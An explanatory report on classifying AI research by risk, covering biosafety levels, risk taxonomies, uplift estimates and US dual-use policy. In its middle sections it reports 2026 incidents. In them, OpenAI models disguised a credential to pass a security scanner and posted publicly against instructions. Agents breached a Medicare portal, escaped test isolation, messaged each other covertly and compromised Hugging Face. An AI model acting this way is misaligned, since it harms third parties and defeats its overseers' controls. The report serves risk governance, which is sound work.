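# Classifying AI research by risk before it is put to use

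## What classifying AI research by risk involves

Classifying AI research by risk means sorting research, or what it produces, into classes by how much harm it could do, and setting precautions for each class. The aim is to settle those precautions before operational use, meaning before anyone uses an AI system for real tasks, whether for customers or inside the organisation that built it. Few people would want the same rules for a team studying how to make a chatbot politer and a team training a program to break into computers, even though the two may use the same methods and hardware.

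Most existing schemes classify finished models or systems and set the safeguards each needs before release. Fewer classify the research itself. Many of the ideas in those schemes come from biology, where regulators have long singled out "dual-use research of concern", which is legitimate research whose results someone could misapply, with little change, to do serious harm.

In this report, to classify research means to sort it by risk, whereas a government classifies a document by making it secret. A project in the highest risk class can still appear in an open journal, and a government can keep a harmless project secret for diplomatic reasons. The two meanings overlap only where secrecy is one of the precautions for a dangerous class, as it is under some secrecy rules.

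A hazard is something that could do harm, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm would be. A virus is the same hazard in a sealed freezer as on an open bench, but the risk is far lower in the freezer. In AI research, the hazard is mostly what a model can do, or what a dataset or paper would enable a reader to do. The risk also depends on the surroundings, such as whether the model can reach the internet and whether anyone is monitoring it.

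Analysts often multiply likelihood by severity. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million equals a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million, since both give an expected loss of $100,000. Whether a scheme should treat the two alike is debatable, because an average doesn't show whether a loss can be repaired. New kinds of research also have no accident statistics from which to estimate likelihood, so a scheme can easily end up grading hazard alone.

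### The parts of a scheme

A classification scheme has six parts: the thing it classifies, the criteria, the tiers, the consequences of each tier, the person or body that assigns a tier, and the time of assignment. Biosafety levels, the four-step scale laboratories use to match their containment to the organisms they handle, have all six. The AI developer Anthropic borrowed the pattern for its AI Safety Levels, which grade models. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes the biosafety scale roughly as follows.

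| Level | Work it covers | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood organisms not known to consistently cause disease in adults with healthy immune systems | Train and supervise staff; open benches are usually enough |
| 2 | Organisms of moderate hazard | Restrict access during work; use safety cabinets or similar containment for anything that may throw infectious droplets into the air |
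| 3 | Organisms that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Train staff specifically for potentially lethal organisms, under supervisors competent with infectious ones |
| 4 | Dangerous, exotic organisms with a high risk of life-threatening disease, and related ones whose risk of transmission is unknown | Control access; handle everything in sealed cabinets or in positive-pressure suits; engineer the building against escape |

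Biosafety levels apply to laboratory work with a particular organism, not to the organism alone. US biosafety guidelines count the nature of the work among their criteria, since growing a microbe in bulk is more dangerous than looking at a killed sample. In AI research, a scheme could classify projects, experiments, datasets, models, systems or publications. The choice matters because a scheme that classifies only models does not cover a dataset of dangerous instructions, and a single project can produce both harmless code and training data that should have restricted access.

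The other criteria in the US guidelines are how infectious the organism is, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and where the organism came from. Biologists can measure much of this, and two laboratories studying the same microbe will often agree. Grading is harder for AI researchers. They may want to assess misuse potential (how much a piece of research would help someone who wants to cause harm) or autonomy (how far a system can act without a person deciding each step), but there is no agreed way to measure either.

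A classification scheme needs rules for separating one tier from the next. The border between biosafety levels 2 and 3 depends largely on whether an organism can cause serious disease through the air. A close relative of a level 4 organism stays at level 4 until there are enough data to confirm or change its level, so uncertainty leads to a higher classification. An AI scheme could adopt the opposite default and leave research in a low tier until someone demonstrates danger. The two defaults would give the same answers for well-understood work, but a lot of frontier AI research is not well understood, and its classification would depend mostly on which default the scheme used.

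A risk tier has an effect only if requirements are attached to it. In biosafety, the requirements cover training, supervision, access, equipment and the building itself, and each level adds to those of the level below. A laboratory that cannot afford level 4 engineering cannot do level 4 work, so the classification partly determines who does the research. The natural counterparts in AI are isolated computers, monitoring, limits on who can copy a model, and required permission to start or publish research.

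In biosafety, experts from many institutions recommend levels for known organisms. Each laboratory then assesses its own planned work before starting on a new organism, and keeps reviewing the decision afterwards. The guidelines advise laboratories to consult an outside professional or expert body when making this assessment.

The comparison between biological research and AI research is weakest on timing. A known bacterium mostly behaves the same from one month to the next, but a model in training acquires abilities that nobody could have measured when the project began, so the risk class assigned at the start may no longer be right by the end.

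### The stages before release

AI research usually passes through design, data collection, training, testing, internal use and publication, though the stages overlap and a project may skip some. Harm is possible at nearly every stage.

The design stage causes the least direct harm, since a plan harms people mainly if it gives someone else a dangerous idea. But design decisions, such as giving a system access to the internet, determine much of the later hazard. Even before there is a working model, researchers collecting data can invade people's privacy, infringe copyright, or bring together dangerous instructions that were harder to use while scattered.

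In many kinds of training, a model only processes data, and nothing outside the computer changes. But in reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for success. When those tasks involve running code or looking things up, the model acts on real computers while it learns. Testing can be even more dangerous, because testers want to know everything a model can do and may remove safeguards that always stay in place for customers.

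Developers often put a model to operational use internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods and made available for limited internal use. The model behaved in ways that the tests before internal use had missed. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential to get through. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that judges the whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately. It then restored limited access.

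Unlike the other stages, publication can't be undone. There was a small, harmless example of this during an internal evaluation of the same model on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The model found a better training recipe and got around the restrictions on its test environment to post the recipe on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI had told it to post only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post publicly, and the model followed those. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. If the recipe had been for something dangerous, closing the post would have achieved very little.

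### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government later presented to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively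 minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, and said that a taskforce would examine whether the breach was illegal.

The breach went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing a vast number of past training and test runs. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, and staff there first saw the email the next day.

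OpenAI states in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the unauthorised access to Australian government websites happened "during internal training and evaluation". Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. The stage is firmly established because OpenAI itself reported it, while the model's status is slightly less certain.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest incident. It reports that in July, during internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models escaped their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI's named product line, also took part.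 The trouble had begun during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant, and the tests resumed.

The tests gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere for answers. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents kept trying and searched other people's computers for answers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

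OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. It later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of task, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The result clearly illustrates the difference between hazard and risk, because the likelihood of harm changed greatly while the model's abilities stayed the same.

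There were many smaller cases. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model of the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that OpenAI placed all six of the cases it published on 16 September in training or evaluation. Outside testers saw similar behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that started on 25 July. The best-documented cases all happened while OpenAI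 or somebody else was training or testing a model, though it would be wrong to conclude that every incident involved an unreleased model.

A scheme that classifies models as they approach release would have missed the model mainly responsible for what happened in July, because that model was never going to be released. To cover it, a scheme would have needed to classify the training run or the test before it started, and to review that classification when the first odd behaviour appeared in May.

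OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For its stronger Astra-class models, the requirement extends to all other work with tools. This is a small classification scheme that uses capability and tool use to decide which research is monitored. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff can also stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. But OpenAI applies the monitoring rule to itself, and the rule doesn't consider what the research is about, so a run that teaches hacking gets the same monitoring as one that teaches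 bookkeeping if the model and tools are the same.

### The lack of a common scheme

No scheme for classifying AI research by risk is generally accepted. The closest equivalents are company safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, each setting out its own approach to catastrophic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) needed 65 weighted criteria to compare what the companies commit to.

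AI developers have no settled practice even for the easier job of reporting what has already gone wrong. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not authorise or want) in training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, and for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI development itself, but proposed no classes or criteria for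 it.

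## Sorting risks into domains

Reviewers need to know which harms to look for before they can grade a piece of research. Classification schemes usually list risk domains, which are broad kinds or causes of harm, such as misuse or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system). The domain affects who should review a project and which precautions it needs. If a project might help someone build a weapon, the reviewers should include a weapons specialist, and the obvious precaution is to restrict who sees the results. If an agent might get out of its test environment, the project needs isolation and monitoring, but publishing the paper afterwards may be fine.

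Nearly all the existing lists sort risks from AI in general, or from finished models and services. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to sorting research. They collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and one of the two researchers read each paper's title and abstract and gave it up to three labels from a list of risks and remedies. But the risk labels record what a paper is about. A paper on blocking requests for bioweapon recipes could get the same label as a paper containing such a recipe, so the labels show which risks the field studies but not how hazardous a paper is to publish.

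### Cause and outcome

Risks can be sorted by outcome, meaning the harm that results, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or discrimination, or by cause, meaning who acts, with what intent and at what stage. Sorting by outcome would put OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 in the same category as a criminal gang using a chatbot to break into the same company, since both are cyberattacks. Their causes have little in common, though. The gang would have chosen its target and used a released product, while OpenAI's models found their own way out during a test and nobody at the company intended it. A reviewer who knew only the outcome might recommend vetting customers, which would not have made OpenAI's tests any safer.

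Sorting research by outcome works best when the project has a dangerous subject, such as pathogens or malware. It works badly for general methods, since a better way of training agents could contribute to almost any harm on the list, or to none. Sorting by cause is also limited, because a reviewer can find out who is running a project and what stage it has reached, but can only guess at the intentions of those who later read the results.

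*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks entirely by cause. It focuses on harm to society as a whole and on who is accountable for it. Its decision tree classifies each harm by whose actions led to it, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The idea comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and branch on conditions until they have covered every way of reaching it. If the branches at each point cover every possibility, every harm has a place in the tree. Critch and Russell concede that this guarantees little by itself, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

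*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the six types the tree produces: diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. Diffusion of responsibility is probably the most useful, because it covers harm without a culprit. Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as an example, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. A reviewer examining any one of the algorithms might well have found nothing wrong with it.

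Some schemes sort risks by both cause and outcome. Tang and colleagues (2024, summarised in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update*, 2025) classify the risks of AI agents that do scientific research by the user's intent, the scientific field, and whether the harm falls on nature, human health or society.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks drawn from other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they compiled it in *The AI risk repository* (2026). In April 2024 they searched an academic index and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. These searches, along with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of them, using machine-learning software to put those most likely to be relevant first, and stopped when further screening seemed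 unlikely to find anything new. They then read 91 documents in full, kept 43, and later added 31 more that experts suggested.

The repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in their original wording where possible. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the current total as "over 1700". The first version, from August 2024, had about 770.

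The team had hoped for a single classification, but some documents focused on causes and others on outcomes, and neither kind fitted inside the other. An early version of the work, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), notes, for example, that "diffusion of responsibility" does not map onto a narrow category like "noisy training data". The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified the risks under both.

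The causal taxonomy has three parts. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Intent is whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option, used for example when a risk arises from people and AI systems interacting or is described too vaguely to place. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and they classify 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional.

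The risks are split much less evenly by timing, with 62% occurring after deployment and only 13% before it. Anyone using the repository to classify research can therefore draw on only a small part of it. The percentages measure how often documents list a risk, not how often it happens, so they don't prove that people neglect the earlier stages. The timing categories also don't include a separate one for internal use.

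The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
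| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
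| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

Some of the domains that Slattery and colleagues present as outcomes are causes or hazards. "Malicious actors" and "competitive dynamics" are causes, the latter meaning that developers or states race each other and cut corners on safety. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard. This mixture creates overlaps. An AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon belongs under weapons, because a person is misusing it, and also under dangerous capabilities, because the system has the ability to help.

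When a risk fitted several subdomains, the coders put it only in the most relevant one. This simplifies the counts but would be a poor rule for reviewing research, because the second most relevant subdomain may require a precaution that the first doesn't. One person coded each risk, consulting the others when needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would place new risks in the same categories.

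### What experts think of the 24 subdomains

The repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity. To get some, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

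The experts rated severity only in subdomains they said they knew, so the number of raters per subdomain varied from 34 to 163. For each subdomain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

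If nothing changed, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These are the five that they rated most severe if nothing changed:

| Subdomain | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
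| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

These probabilities may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they were rating the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths, so they are weak evidence that the survey's probabilities are too high.

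The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes a loss of $100 billion, which is far less bad than a million deaths and far easier to imagine. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. An expert thinking about money could therefore give a high probability without expecting mass casualties.

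The ranking is weak too, since the five severity scores differ by only 0.05 and their intervals overlap heavily. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. The survey is better evidence that specialists consider few of the 24 subdomains safe to ignore. It also can't be used to grade a project, because its numbers estimate what AI might do through everyone's actions combined. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't apply to a single experiment on them.

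Experts struggled to rate the AI welfare subdomain because the severity scale did not include harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues therefore caution against reading the subdomain's low score as a sign that it is unimportant. Adding a domain to a list achieves little if the severity scale does not cover the harm involved.

### Shorter lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with the help of over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups eight risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control. The third category, systemic risks from widespread use across society, covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. The list therefore includes accidents and some structural harms,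 which arise from the interaction of many people and systems rather than from any single one.

The 2026 edition of the report deliberately omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the rest to other bodies. That scope is reasonable for a report on the most advanced AI, but it's awkward for classifying research, because privacy and copyright problems can arise as early as data collection.

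The South Korean internet company NAVER (2024) divided the harms into two domains. The first is loss of control, the fear that people will lose control over AI systems as they become more sophisticated. The second is misuse, in which people deliberately manipulate those systems "to catastrophic effect". NAVER used a risk assessment scale for loss of control and a risk assessment matrix for misuse. An advantage of such a short list is that once a risk has been assigned to a domain, the assessor also knows which procedure to use.

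But neither domain covers an ordinary accident with an unsophisticated system or a structural harm like the flash crash. NAVER did mention the technology's limitations as an issue for trust and safety, but didn't give them a separate domain. The split may be out of date, since NAVER has published a second version of its framework with its own risk taxonomy, and Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reports that the company has widened the scope from individual models to whole AI services. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative also summarises, has four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic. This list is almost as short as NAVER's original and covers both gaps.

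None of these lists has a domain for legal risk, the chance that research, or what a system does during it, breaks the law or creates liability. The repository's "governance failure" covers laws and oversight that are too weak, not violations of existing laws. The EU's code of practice doesn't fill the gap either, since the four systemic risks it names are kinds of harm. Whoever approves a project needs to know its legal risk, though it makes some sense to leave that risk out of a list of harms, because a project can break a law without hurting anyone.

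### Hard cases

A single label works poorly when a harm takes several steps. Chin proposes describing the steps as a causal pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A reviewer can then ask which step a project contributes to and where a safeguard would interrupt the sequence.

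Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, whether the AI system is succeeding or failing at its task, and how far the effects spread. These dimensions are more informative than a label but not obviously easier to assign correctly. For example, Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having an "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved in the activity, but an epidemic caused by a biological weapon could harm many people who were not involved.

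Suppose a careless user gives an agent access to all of a company's files when it needs only one folder, and the agent deletes the wrong files. NAVER's two domains don't fit, because nobody meant any harm and people could have stopped the agent at any time. The repository's "overreliance and unsafe use" fits fairly well. One label is enough, and "accident" is probably the best one, because there was a single mistake and the obvious remedy is to give the agent less access. If the agent had sought the extra access itself, as OpenAI's did in 2026, the case would also need a label for loss of control.

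The risk of an insider secretly training a model to serve hidden aims needs two labels from the start, misuse and loss of control. The insider is misusing the research, and everyone else is left with a model they cannot reliably correct. The repository's rule would make a coder pick one subdomain. "AI pursuing its own goals" is a plausible choice, because its definition allows for people introducing the bad behaviour during development, but it emphasises the model rather than the insider. The two labels also lead to different precautions. Misuse calls for limits on who can change the training data, and perhaps a second person's approval, while loss of control calls for tests for hidden behaviour and monitoring in case the tests miss it.

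Suppose one team publishes a program that predicts how poisonous a molecule is, so that drug developers can discard the bad candidates. Another team publishes a program that works out how to make a given molecule. Each is useful and fairly harmless alone, but together they could help someone choose a poison and produce it. No label on either paper describes this combined risk well, but a pathway does, because it lets the second team's reviewer see that the first program is already public and that the new one would supply a missing step.

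Somebody has to think of each combination, though, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. Reviewers would probably draw pathways only in a few sensitive fields and miss combinations from other fields.

### A few broad domains or many narrow ones

Broad domains are easy to apply because there are fewer boundaries to dispute, and a researcher can often tell within minutes whether a project raises a question of misuse or of loss of control. Saeri and colleagues stopped at 24 categories because finer ones would have overburdened their experts, even though one category ranged from national autonomous weapons programmes to individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. Assessing even 24 risks in any depth would be excessive for a small experiment.

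The main argument for many narrow domains is that people tend not to look for risks that aren't on their list. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in the repository cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and that just 7% include risks from several AI systems interacting. Such interaction was part of what went wrong in OpenAI's tests. Stelling and colleagues found that company safety frameworks also tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and that most score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

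A longer list still has gaps. The repository collects risks from existing lists, so it will always be late to include new ones, and none of its 24 subdomains covers legal risk.

It seems best to use the long list for finding risks and a short one for sorting them. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A reviewer could run through them quickly, add questions about the law and about anything not listed, and then assign the project to whichever of four or five broad domains apply. Disagreement over a risk's narrow category would then matter much less, as long as somebody had noticed the risk.

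## Grading misuse potential

After a reviewer flags a project for possible misuse, someone has to judge how serious the concern is. Misuse potential depends on how much the research would help someone who wants to cause harm, and this can be very different from how dangerous the subject sounds. A paper on nerve agents may give a poisoner nothing that isn't already in a library, while a dull improvement in laboratory software could remove the step at which most attempts fail.

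The usual measure of this help is uplift, the added chance of success that a tool or result gives a harmful actor, compared with what was already available. Uplift leads to an estimate of harm as follows:

added expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries × (chance of success with the research − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose that 100 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, that each has a 1% chance of trying each year, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. If a new paper raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 200, expected deaths a year.

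If earlier publications had already raised the chance of success without the paper to 2.5%, the paper would still bring it to 3%, but it would add only half a percentage point, and the result would fall to 50 deaths. The paper is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to know what a harmful actor could already do in order to grade it. That baseline may well be the hardest number to agree on.

The formula includes only research's effect on the chance of success, but a paper could also encourage more people to try. If the paper in the first case also doubled the chance of an attempt to 2%, expected deaths would rise from 100 a year to 600, an increase of 500 instead of 200. Research can also improve defences, in which case the added harm may be negative.

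### Measuring uplift

Most of the evidence on uplift from AI concerns finished models, not research. A typical trial compares the performance of people given a language model and the internet with that of people given only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the biological trials and found more uplift in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. But in a randomised trial of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks of the kind used to build viruses, although novices with the models made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. Two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation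 RAND, also found no statistically significant uplift in planning biological attacks.

"Not significant" does not mean zero. A trial would need about 1,500 participants, roughly ten times as many as the laboratory trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 1% to 3%. A rise that small still matters when one success could kill thousands. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis for the claim that such trials understate the risk. The figure of 4.16 doesn't belong in the formula either, since accuracy on a set of tasks is not the chance of completing an attack.

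Uplift also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could have greater consequences. It therefore makes sense to apply the formula to each group separately and add the results, because an average would obscure which group contributes most to the risk.

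### Thresholds for intolerable risk

Classifying research by its estimated harm requires thresholds between the classes. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and several have since published thresholds for help with weapons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments on how to choose such thresholds. It covers eight kinds of risk from frontier models, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

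For misuse, their most useful recommendation is to compare a model with an appropriate "base case", so that evaluators can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. They also recommend a margin of safety and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

Some researchers want to base thresholds directly on risk, meaning likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. In the invented example, if the chance of success with the paper could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, the added deaths range from 50 to 500 a year. Testing what a model can do is easier, but capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

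If the base case moves as papers are published, several papers can together add more risk than a scheme would allow from one. Suppose a scheme restricts any paper that adds more than 100 expected deaths a year. The paper that raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% would be restricted. But if four papers each raise it by half a percentage point, each adds only 50 and none is restricted, although together they do the same damage. A scheme could prevent this by fixing the base case at a certain date, but the third paper would then exceed the limit only because of the first two.

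### Dual-use research of concern in the United States

For more than a decade, the United States has graded biological research by what its results could do. Its rules classify research projects, so they are a closer model for AI research than most AI schemes are. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the current debate to a 2005 paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, followed some years later by experiments that made a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. In both cases, the researchers said the work would help protect the public, and critics doubted that the benefit justified the risk.

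The first policy for research institutions, from September 2014, applied to work on any of 15 dangerous pathogens (The Scientist, *Dangerous Research Regs Released*). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was meant to replace this policy and two others with a single two-category system.

Research belonged in Category 1 if it met three conditions. It had to involve a pathogen or toxin on a much longer list. Experts had to "reasonably anticipate" at least one of nine outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. And the institution or the funder had to judge that someone could misapply the results, with little or no change, to pose a significant threat. Category 2 covered work expected to create or use pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that were either enhanced by researchers or extinct. It had no fixed list of pathogens,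 and a federal department also reviewed the work if the funding agency belonged to one.

The U.S. Government defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that people with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". These experts did not need to be confident that it would happen, but a technically possible outcome did not count if it was highly unlikely.

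The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to revise or replace the policy. The order also directed officials to arrange the suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means research that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. It allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the government took more than fourteen months.

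The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was approved on 20 July 2026. Its classes determine whether a project can receive federal money at all.

| Class in the 2026 policy | What puts research in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |
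| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | It could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Funding only after an independent board has reviewed it |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | It takes place in a listed country, or abroad with a listed institution or person | No federal funding |
| Other risky international research | It could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight | Funding only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

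The seven outcomes resemble the nine in the 2024 policy. They include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, undermining immunity to it and recreating an extinct one. But the new policy has no list of pathogens, and the U.S. Government describes the change as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. Harm to society means, for example, an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly.

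Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either of the gain-of-function classes. If it might, they and a committee at their institution analyse the risks and benefits. The independent board then normally has 90 days to advise the funder, and it may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy gave the government until October 2026 to set up the board and institutions until January 2027 to set up their committees.

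The seven outcomes do little to distinguish misuse from accidents. A more transmissible virus is dangerous whether someone releases it deliberately or by accident, and the 2026 definition of the banned class no longer includes the separate question of whether someone could misapply the results. Neither policy's definitions include uplift over a baseline, so both policies mostly grade hazard.

### What the 2026 policy does about AI

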